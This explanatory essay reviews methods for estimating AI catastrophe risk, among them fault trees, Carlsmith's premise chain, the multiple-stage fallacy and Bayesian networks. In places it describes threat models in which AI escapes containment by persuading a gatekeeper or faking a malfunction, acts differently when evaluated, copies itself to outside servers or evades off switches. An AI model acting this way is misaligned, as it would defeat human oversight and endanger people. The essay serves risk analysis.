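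A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were missing. The two in this tree are misalignment with containment failure, and theft with catastrophic use. To rule out the top event, people must prevent at least one event in each set. The only event in a one-event set is a single point of failure.

Cut sets also help analysts avoid counting a shared event twice. Suppose the other route began with sabotage by an employee (0.1) instead of theft, and needed the same containment failure as the misalignment route. Calculating gate by gate would again give 0.0788, because it treats the containment failure as two independent events. It is a single event, so the correct figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.074. The error is small here because an OR gate joins the routes. If the same event appeared on both sides of an AND gate,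 calculating gate by gate would wrongly square its probability, from 0.2 to 0.04.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect them, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Its outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. Nuclear engineers combine the two methods. For example, they use an event tree to set out what could follow a burst pipe and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system is to fail.

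### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The scenario begins when people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI produces a series of increasingly intelligent AIs, a process called takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe.

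That catastrophe is the top event. It occurs only if a superintelligence gains the decisive advantage AND its actions are unsafe. Each of these branches has three conditions, and all six must hold.

| Branch | Condition | Causes shown below it | Interventions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Superintelligence from takeoff is possible | None | None |
| Decisive advantage | Somebody creates a seed AI | A new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else | Review boards for risky research |
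| Decisive advantage | Containment fails | Failure of limits on takeoff; failure to contain the finished superintelligence | Human enhancement, review boards, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
| Unsafe actions | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Failures of theory, implementation and other kinds | Encouraging safety research |
| Unsafe actions | The AI does not make its own goals safe | None | None |
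| Unsafe actions | Nothing deters the superintelligence | None | None |

The top of the tree is therefore a chain of premises, similar in form to the argument about power-seeking AI to which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later assigned probabilities. It also depends on the definition of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Someone who counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe would drop the last three conditions, which would leave the probability unchanged or raise it.

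The lower layers contain more OR gates. A seed AI of new design could be a general intelligence at about human level, a system that specialises in AI research but is otherwise below that level, or a system partly modelled on the brain. Whole brain emulation has an AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital description and running the simulation.

Under containment, a takeoff can be hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft, and either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containment of the finished superintelligence fails if the developers use none or if the AI escapes, for example by persuading a gatekeeper to release it or by pretending to malfunction so that people switch off the controls. The paper is inconsistent about how these two parts combine. It first states that containment fails if the takeoff limits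 fail *or* the superintelligence escapes, then implies that both must happen. The authors seem to have intended AND, since they define containment as anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If each part had a probability of 0.5, the result would be 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

The part on safe goals covers three kinds of attempt: proving safety mathematically before launch, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and any others. Each can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events.

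Barrett and Baum also draw a version of this part organised by specific safety measures, and they mark two of its gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which is right. One gate joins four kinds of measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and others. It is an AND gate if any one measure is enough for safety, because all four must then fail for the AI to be unsafe. It is an OR gate if safety requires all four, because a single failure then makes the AI unsafe. If each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.2, the probability that the AI is unsafe is 0.16% with the AND gate and 59% with the OR gate, so uncertainty about the gate could matter far more than uncertainty about the 0.2. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the tree, which would at least make the disagreement visible.

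The model includes decision nodes, a feature of influence diagrams, to show where people could intervene and how their choices might affect later events. There are five kinds of intervention. Review boards could stop risky projects or require containment. Funders and others could encourage safety research, and enhanced humans might be able to keep up with a soft takeoff. Confinement uses the AI's own hardware or software to restrict what it can do, while enforcement uses other AIs to restrain it. Each intervention has a separate arrow to every basic event it might affect, because its effect may differ between events. For example, a review board might affect a large project to imitate parts of the brain more than an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

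Barrett and Baum's fault tree provides a structure for estimating existential risk, but the paper contains no probabilities. Each event in the model either happens or doesn't. They considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research, though they called quantifying them an important task for later work.

### Fault and event trees in AI risk management

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and selected ten, leaving out fault trees and event trees. They object mainly that these trees reduce a risk to linear chains of events that either happen or don't, whereas an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another. They add that engineers developed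 the methods to assess hardware, which they expect to be much less critical for catastrophic risks from AI. They would reconsider such techniques if hardware became more important, for example if developers used one AI system to keep a dangerous one in check.

Two of the ten selected techniques resemble fault trees, however. A fishbone diagram works back from a risk to its causes under headings such as people, equipment and methods. A bow tie diagram has causes on the left, the feared event in the middle and consequences on the right, with safeguards marked on both sides. For a model that copies itself during training, Koessler and Schuett list access to extra hardware as a cause and physical isolation as a safeguard against it. One possible consequence is that copies might evade the off switch, and developers could prepare by building tools to detect the copies.

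Touzet and colleagues are more favourable to fault trees. They recommend mapping the routes to harm with fault or event trees, then quantifying them with methods such as Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between causes. Since nobody can quantify every route, they would use minimal cut sets to decide which to study first. Despite the different verdicts, their review and Koessler and Schuett's both use tree-like diagrams to find causes, and neither relies on a tree alone for a probability. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop had reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

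Nuclear engineers estimate failure probabilities from historical records, component tests and expert judgment, whereas AI analysts have to rely mostly on expert judgment.

### Limits of the method

A fault tree includes only the routes its builders thought of. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Koessler and Schuett criticise a related paper by Barrett and Baum for considering only a single superintelligence that escapes control, and the tree described above has much the same focus. That tree leaves out, for instance, terrorists who use a less capable system to make a pathogen.

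The bound holds only if the routes in the tree have accurate probabilities. Omitting a route under an OR gate makes the result too low, but omitting a necessary condition under an AND gate makes it too high. In the small example, if a catastrophe also requires that people fail to regain control after containment breaks down, 0.06 is an overestimate. Barrett and Baum add catch-all events such as "other seed AI" to make the tree formally complete, which is honest, but it is hard to see what evidence could supply a probability for them.

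The assumption that causes are independent is another weak point. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models make it and that it is "rarely justified", because a model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. The resulting errors are worst under AND gates. If misalignment has a probability of 0.3 and containment failure 0.2, the probability of both could be anything from 0, if they never occur together, to 0.2, if containment fails only for misaligned systems. The figure of 0.06 assumes they are independent. By contrast, an OR gate joining routes with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 must give between 0.06 and 0.08, however the routes are related.

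For AI, the true figure is probably above 0.06, since a misaligned system has more reason to resist containment. If containment fails for half of all misaligned systems, the route has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An analyst can get the correct product by entering the 0.5 directly, but this method soon becomes unwieldy when many events in the tree share causes.

Some accidents happen although no component breaks. Koessler and Schuett give an example from aircraft brakes, in which the wheel-speed signals briefly drop to zero during anti-skid operation and both of the controllers that read them then use a wrong estimate of what the aircraft is doing. A fault tree that treated the controllers as independent backups would miss this. The example comes from system-theoretic process analysis, a technique that examines how controllers, instructions and feedback interact. Applied to AI, the technique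 might identify a scenario in which a researcher becomes convinced over many conversations that a model is conscious, and gives it internet access to free it. A fault tree can include this scenario too, but an analyst who asks only which part might break is unlikely to think of it. Researchers still dispute whether the newer technique finds more causes than older ones or just different ones.

Feedback is hard to represent in a fault tree, which has no loops. If one company cuts its safety testing because a rival did, and the rival then cuts further, each company's cuts cause the other's. The analyst has to break this cycle into separate steps or leave it out.

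A more serious difficulty for existential risk is that an AI system, unlike a faulty pump, may act against its safeguards. Suppose a system has three barriers around it, and each has a 5% chance of being open on any given day, independently of the others and of other days. An accident that strikes one barrier at random gets through 5% of the time. A system that can check all three gets through if any of them is open, which happens 14% of the time. If it can keep checking for 30 days, its chance of getting through rises to 99%. The barriers' failure rate is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone is not enough to calculate the risk.

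Tests may not give the right probability either. If containment fails in 20 of 100 trials, an analyst might enter 0.2 as the probability of failure, as they would for a valve. But participants in the workshop were concerned that AI systems can recognise when they are being evaluated, and a system that behaves differently in trials could have a very different failure rate in use. Barrett and Baum include escape by deception in their tree, so the method can represent this kind of failure. Estimating its probability, however, would require knowing the system's capabilities and goals, which are much of what people disagree about when they discuss AI risk.

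### Using a tree without a trustworthy total

Defenders of fault trees usually reply that a tree can help people choose interventions even if nobody believes the probability it gives for the top event. Barrett and Baum defend their unquantified model this way, and add that it can show which early events to watch for and which uncertainties matter most. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that building a model exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence before anyone adds numbers.

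AI developers could use a fault tree as a list of failures to guard against, much as the US Navy does in SUBSAFE, its programme for certifying that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, SUBSAFE engineers use fault and event trees to find the ways a submarine could be lost, and must show through measurements and tests that it can withstand those failures. The programme does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. AI developers do not yet have an equivalent of testing a hull under pressure.

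A fault tree's structure can show, without any probabilities, which interventions would be enough to prevent the top event. In the superintelligence tree, preventing any one of the six main conditions is enough, because every cut set includes all six. Stopping only one type of seed AI would still leave the other types available. This analysis covers only the routes in the tree.

Deciding which intervention would help *most* usually requires numbers. In the small example, halving the chance of containment failure lowers the total from 7.9% to 4.9%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it only to 6.9%. Better containment still helps more if both routes are ten times less likely. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about separate models, which may disagree widely about the size of a risk and still rank the interventions in the same order. But if only the probability of misalignment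 is wrong, and should be 0.03 instead of 0.3, the total is 2.6%. Halving the chance of containment failure then lowers it to 2.3%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 1.6%, so preventing theft becomes the better choice. An error that affects every route equally can leave the ranking unchanged, but an error in the probability of misalignment affects only one route, and that probability is among the most disputed numbers in the tree.

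## Multiplying the steps of an argument

Barrett and Baum's tree has a chain of six conditions at the top, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur. Someone who wants a probability from such a chain can skip the lower layers and estimate each condition directly. For three steps the calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". Unlike the AND-gate formula for independent causes, this rule is exact however the steps depend on one another, because each factor already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The hard part is judging those factors.

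### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power over people because power helps them reach their objectives, and people fail to stop them. The probabilities are Carlsmith's credences for events by 2070, each conditional on the rows above it being true.

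| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
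| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first number from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He left a 20% chance that the premise about incentives is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans strategically, could do most of the work people want done. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem, and a system would need a fairly particular set of motives to hide its aims until deployment. But a company might deploy a system despite doubts about it, because it is profitable or a rival is about to release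 one.

For the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to give people warning, but doubted that all developers would respond with enough care. The fifth premise requires a big jump from $1 trillion in damage, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He admitted he had not thought much about the last premise.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the premises. Small changes to the premises would be enough to produce this increase, since raising 65% to 75%, 80% to 92% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear in the table doubles the result.

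### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve reviewers of the draft gave their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, some with expertise in AI. They first answered alone, then compared arguments on a shared platform and made their final revisions in May 2023. All figures are percentages, and the columns follow the order of the premises.

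| Respondent | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous academic | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | well below 1 | well below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
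| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | | | >77 |
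| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The highest reviewer's estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, although the middle two are 2% and 3.5%. Moderate disagreements about individual premises can compound into a large one. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ by at most a factor of five on any single premise, but the product of Kokotajlo's six numbers is more than 100 times that of Garfinkel's.

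Two premises account for most of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's. Thorstad gives 0.1% to the third premise, that alignment will be difficult, and 0.5% to disempowerment, while Carlsmith gives 40% to each. Thorstad objects partly to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power is useful for most goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this idea and that none of its leading defences establishes one. If he is right, people should be less confident in the third premise. But a failed argument for a claim doesn't make the claim 99.9% likely to be false, so a figure as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence that power-seeking would be rare or easy to prevent.

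The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their medians multiply to 42% for the first three, compared with his 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. They apparently expected people to build systems that are hard to align and then contain the damage. Their answer to the final premise also lowers the total, though that answer depends partly on values.

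Multiplying all six medians gives 0.2%, but the median of the superforecasters' overall estimates was 1%. The two figures can differ because the person in the middle on one premise is often not in the middle on the next. In answer to separate questions, the group gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from such a system escaping control by 2200. They gave Carlsmith's kind of system an 80% chance by 2070, and it is unclear whether the difference in definitions can explain the gap between 80% and 40%.

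Carlsmith did not move far towards their numbers. He found most of their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much their record on short-term questions should count here. Still, the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that the format produces low numbers. The complaint goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%.

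Trump won the nomination, but one surprise can't show that the 2% forecast was wrong, as Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes. The entry has a stronger argument from the odds in late March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied that he then had a 25% chance of the nomination, whereas prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who had got that far was probably much stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chance of passing each remaining stage was higher than Silver's 50%.

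The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a catastrophe requires three steps. If control is hard, each step independently has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first step would be evidence that control is hard. If it happens, the second step has an 82% chance, and if both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is therefore 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

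Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and gave his reasons for them, so he did not overlook this. People may still adjust too little, because imagining a surprising event doesn't change their minds as much as seeing it happen. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk, but it is hard to measure how much it affected his estimate.

A second problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If someone never gives a step more than 90%, six steps multiply to at most 53% and 20 steps to at most 12%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by adding steps. Kokotajlo's row may show some of this reluctance, since his six answers multiply to 44% but his overall estimate was 65%. If he kept his 77% for the first premise, his other five answers would have to average about 97% to reach 65%. He might also have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises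 leave out.

Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" and advised against using it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) likewise claims that the approach systematically gives answers that are too low, using AI takeover as its example.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated in stages the chance that a person frozen after death would one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. He agreed that it is hard to take imagined successes fully into account. But he argued that thinking through the steps helps people notice what could go wrong, and that it works well in practice. Businesses routinely predict what share of people will complete a process by estimating how many get through each step,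 and in his experience this does much better than guessing the overall share directly.

That is a good defence of the method in general but a weak defence of its use for AI. A business can usually measure how many customers drop out at each step and find out within weeks whether its prediction was right, but there is no such record for Carlsmith's steps.

Estimating the conclusion directly has its own bias, however. Carlsmith points out that if a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, a person asked for one number may forget some of them and answer too high. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that giving up on breaking claims into parts would not solve the problem. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he chose both sets of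 numbers and, as he says, had become used to thinking in six steps.

The number of steps in an argument is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar topics with a different set of claims, including a separate one that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Someone who assigned probabilities to those claims could get a different overall probability without having changed their mind about AI.

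### Routes the chain leaves out

Yudkowsky's third objection is that a chain of premises covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's does so by design. It leaves out cases where researchers build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or where a system seeks power without meeting the definition in his first premise. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He also did not count catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which AI systems cause the harm without seeking power. Lifland, who did consider other routes, estimated 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

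Carlsmith therefore describes his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. As with fault trees, the estimate is a lower bound only if the probabilities in the chain are not too high.

Soares and Lifland had a deeper objection to the way the question is set up. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares thought survival should be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Suppose that a safe future requires researchers to solve alignment, companies to adopt the solution, governments to restrain careless actors, and nobody to undo any of this later. If each step has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only 24%. Carlsmith did write a version of his argument in positive terms, but it negates the same six premises, so it doesn't test this objection.

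A person's estimate of the risk may well depend on whether they were asked to list the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. The two lists would give the same answer if all the probabilities were consistent, but in practice they aren't. Working through both lists would at least expose the inconsistency.

### When the steps are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith was unsure of every number he entered. His result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Analysts call doubt about the inputs "parameter uncertainty" and distinguish it from "structural uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the model has the right steps.

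Uncertainty about each step's probability has an odd effect when many steps are multiplied. If a catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, independently of the others, there are 64 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps at 0.9 | Combinations (of 64) | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 30% |
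| 5 | 6 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 15 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.58% | 7% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.13% | 1% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.006% | almost none |

The average probability of a step is 0.55, so the mean risk is 0.55⁶, or about 2.8%. The median is about 0.6%. The risk is below the mean in 57 of the 64 combinations, and the other seven account for 70% of the mean.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates posted under the name Froolow, applied this idea to AI. Bates entered the essay in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI arrives. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions had no 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. Ordinary averages of the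 answers implied a risk above the foundation's 15%. But when Bates accounted for the spread in the answers to each step, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem, most of the possible products of the steps' probabilities were small. The essay's best estimate for AI escaping control is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

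The second claim is about the median, so it could be correct even if the probability of catastrophe is well above 3%. The overall probability of an event is the mean of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely that case is. In the six-step example, anyone offering a fair bet on the catastrophe would have to use 2.8%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, found by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. In the six-step example this gives about 0.6%, the same as the median. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, while another asked what could justify using it to average over possible worlds. Which mean to use seems to depend on what the survey measured. A geometric mean may be a sensible compromise if the 42 people were making rival estimates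 of one number, but the essay presents their answers as different ways the world could be, and in that case the ordinary mean is the right one.

The choice between the mean and the median can change a decision. Suppose that in the six-step example a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100 units. At the mean probability of 2.8%, the expected loss without the precaution is 2.8 units, so the precaution is worth buying. Someone who used the median would put the expected loss at 0.6 units and wrongly decide against the precaution.

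Bates has better grounds for recommending more research into whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. If people could find out which of the 64 combinations was real before deciding, they would buy the precaution only in the 22 most dangerous. The average cost, including the remaining losses, would fall from 1 unit to 0.56. The value of this research can't be worked out from the mean risk alone, which is the same whether the risk is 2.8% in every combination or concentrated in a few.

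Critics also objected that the essay kept the model's structure fixed, and that allowing for other routes to disaster would raise the estimate. Bates agreed that the chance of something going badly wrong because of AI is substantially higher than 1.6%, but was less sure about the narrower event of AI escaping control. A follow-up essay allowed either catastrophe or the solution to alignment to come first, which lowered the estimate by about a third.

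How much the steps vary together may matter more. If the six steps in the example were either all 0.2 or all 0.9, the mean would be 27% instead of 2.8%. The table of reviewers suggests that real answers are somewhat correlated, since Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high answers to almost every question. Nine of the reviewers answered all six questions with definite numbers. Multiplying each person's own answers and averaging the results gives 11%. Combining answers from different reviewers at random, which treats the steps as independent, gives a mean of 5.6%, about half as much. Bayesian networks can represent such connections explicitly, and researchers have built one software model based on Carlsmith's report.

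## Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable, the parent, to another that depends on it directly, the child. The arrows may not form a loop. Each conditional probability table gives the probability of a variable for every combination of its parents' values, and a variable without parents has a single prior probability. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

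P(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | its parents) × P(*X*₂ | its parents) × … × P(*X*ₙ | its parents)

An AND gate is a simple conditional probability table, with 1 in the row where all the parent events have happened and 0 in every other row. Beard and colleagues cite work by Bobbio and colleagues showing that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network. A network can represent more than a fault tree, because the entries in its tables can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and several events can share a cause.

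### Common causes and updating

The small fault tree multiplied a 0.3 chance of misalignment by a 0.2 chance of containment failure to get 0.06, which assumes the two are independent. Suppose instead that competition between developers makes both more likely, because a company in a hurry trains its system less carefully and spends less on containment. Competitive pressure is then a parent of both in the network, and in this invented example it has a probability of 0.5.

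| | With competitive pressure | Without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Containment failure | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.175 | 0.005 | 0.09 |

The separate totals are still 0.3 and 0.2, but the probability of both has risen by half:

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.09

With the theft route from the same fault tree included (probability 0.02, unaffected by competition), the probability of a catastrophe is 10.8% instead of 7.9%.

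Investigators can also use the network to update probabilities when they learn a new fact. If they find that the system is misaligned, the probability of competitive pressure rises from 0.5 to 0.25 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.83. The probability of containment failure then rises from 0.20 to 0.30, because misalignment is evidence of pressure and pressure weakens containment. Misalignment doesn't itself cause containment to fail in this network. If the investigators already knew that the company was under pressure, the probability of containment failure would stay at 0.35 after the discovery.

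When an event has two possible causes, learning that one occurred can make the other less likely. Suppose investigators find a copy of an AI model on an outside server. Either the model copied itself there (prior probability 1%) or a thief put it there (4%), and the two are independent. The discovery raises the probability of self-copying to about 20%. If a thief then confesses truthfully, the probability of self-copying falls back to 1%, because the theft already accounts for the copy.

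If the arrows represent causes, a network can also distinguish observing an event from causing it. Seeing containment hold is some evidence against competitive pressure, so it lowers the probability of misalignment from 30% to about 26%. If a government pays for containment that can't fail, the probability of misalignment stays at 30%, because the payment doesn't change how companies train their systems. The network also shows the effect of reducing the common cause, an option that a fault tree listing only the two failures would omit. Halving the chance of competitive pressure lowers the probability that both failures occur from 9% to 4.75%, nearly as much as halving the chance of containment failure directly, which lowers it to 4.5%.

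### How many numbers a network needs

A yes/no variable with *k* yes/no parents needs 2^*k* table entries, which is 4 with two parents, 32 with five and 1,024 with ten. If each of the ten parents can be low, medium or high, the table needs 59,049 entries. Analysts keep the tables small by leaving out arrows, and each omitted arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

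If each of Carlsmith's six premises could depend on all the earlier ones, a Bayesian network of his argument would need probability tables with a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 entries. He gave one entry from each table, the probability that the premise holds if all the earlier ones do. Those six are enough to calculate the probability that all the premises hold. But they don't include, for example, the probability that AI systems cause $1 trillion of damage if alignment is easy. Without that number, nobody can calculate what a disaster on that scale would imply about the difficulty of alignment.

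Records can supply the entries in a small table for a common event. But 10,000 incidents spread over 1,024 rows would average fewer than ten per row, and the rows that matter for a catastrophe would probably have some of the fewest. Even the two entries for containment failure in the example would require comparing companies with and without competitive pressure, all of which had AI systems capable of escaping and doing enormous harm. No such records exist, so most of the entries have to come from judgment.

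A *noisy-OR gate* reduces the work. The analyst gives each cause a probability *p* of producing the effect by itself, and assumes that the causes act independently:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. The leak is the probability that something outside the diagram produces the effect. Ten parents then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The assumption fails when causes are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose that the ability to write malware and the ability to hide from operators each carry a 1% risk of disaster. With no leak, the gate gives a system with both abilities a risk of about 2%, however much more dangerous hidden malware would be.

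### Networks of arguments about existential catastrophe

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began by mapping the claims behind disagreements about AI risk and how those claims depend on one another. Three of its members, Martin, Chrisman and Englander, later built a quantitative model of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating influence diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also add a spread around each probability, based on how much the reviewers disagreed.

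A separate part of the diagram contains "outside view" arguments, which don't depend on a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. One compares advanced AI to a new species that might displace humans as humans displaced other species. Others are based on the poor track record of disaster predictions and of futurists in general. Users decide how strongly each argument supports the prediction of a catastrophe and how much weight it deserves relative to Carlsmith's premises.

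All the inputs are therefore opinions. In one set of results based on the reviewers' disagreement, half of the simulated experts gave existential catastrophe a probability below 1%, and one in ten gave it more than 15%.

The diagram has many arrows, but the calculation treats uncertainty about each premise as independent of uncertainty about the others. This produces the same effect as in Bates's essay. As the modellers widen the spread around Carlsmith's own numbers, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The modellers warn against treating the lower median as good news, and note that the median would rise instead if the argument listed six things that must go right for humanity to survive.

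Participants in a workshop on the model found a gap in it. Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment is hard, does not specify whether careful developers have aligned systems when reckless ones release misaligned systems. Aligned systems might help with defence, so the later probabilities depend on a variable the model omits. Participants suggested splitting the premise into two, one about whether anyone builds a misaligned system and another about how hard it is to build an aligned one. They also thought $1 trillion of damage was an awkward intermediate step for some scenarios, such as a takeover in which AI systems acquire power legally.

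Building a model like this by hand is slow. Meyer's thesis describes AMTAIR, a project to automate the work by extracting networks from written arguments. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* illustrates the format with a plain-text outline that indents each claim's causes beneath it. In the example, the causes of wet grass are rain and a sprinkler, and the table for wet grass lists four probabilities, from 0.99 if both are present to 0.01 if neither is. For a real argument, AMTAIR would take both the arrows and the probabilities from its text.

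Carlsmith's report is the main test case. The chapter's summary of it, which Meyer attributes to MTAIR, shows why somebody needs to check the inputs. The summary gives six probabilities (0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65) that don't match Carlsmith's. They multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as 5%. Even if the software extracted Carlsmith's numbers accurately, most of the tables would be empty, because he stated only six of the 63 possible entries. Some of the others are zero by definition, but the user or the software would have to supply the rest.

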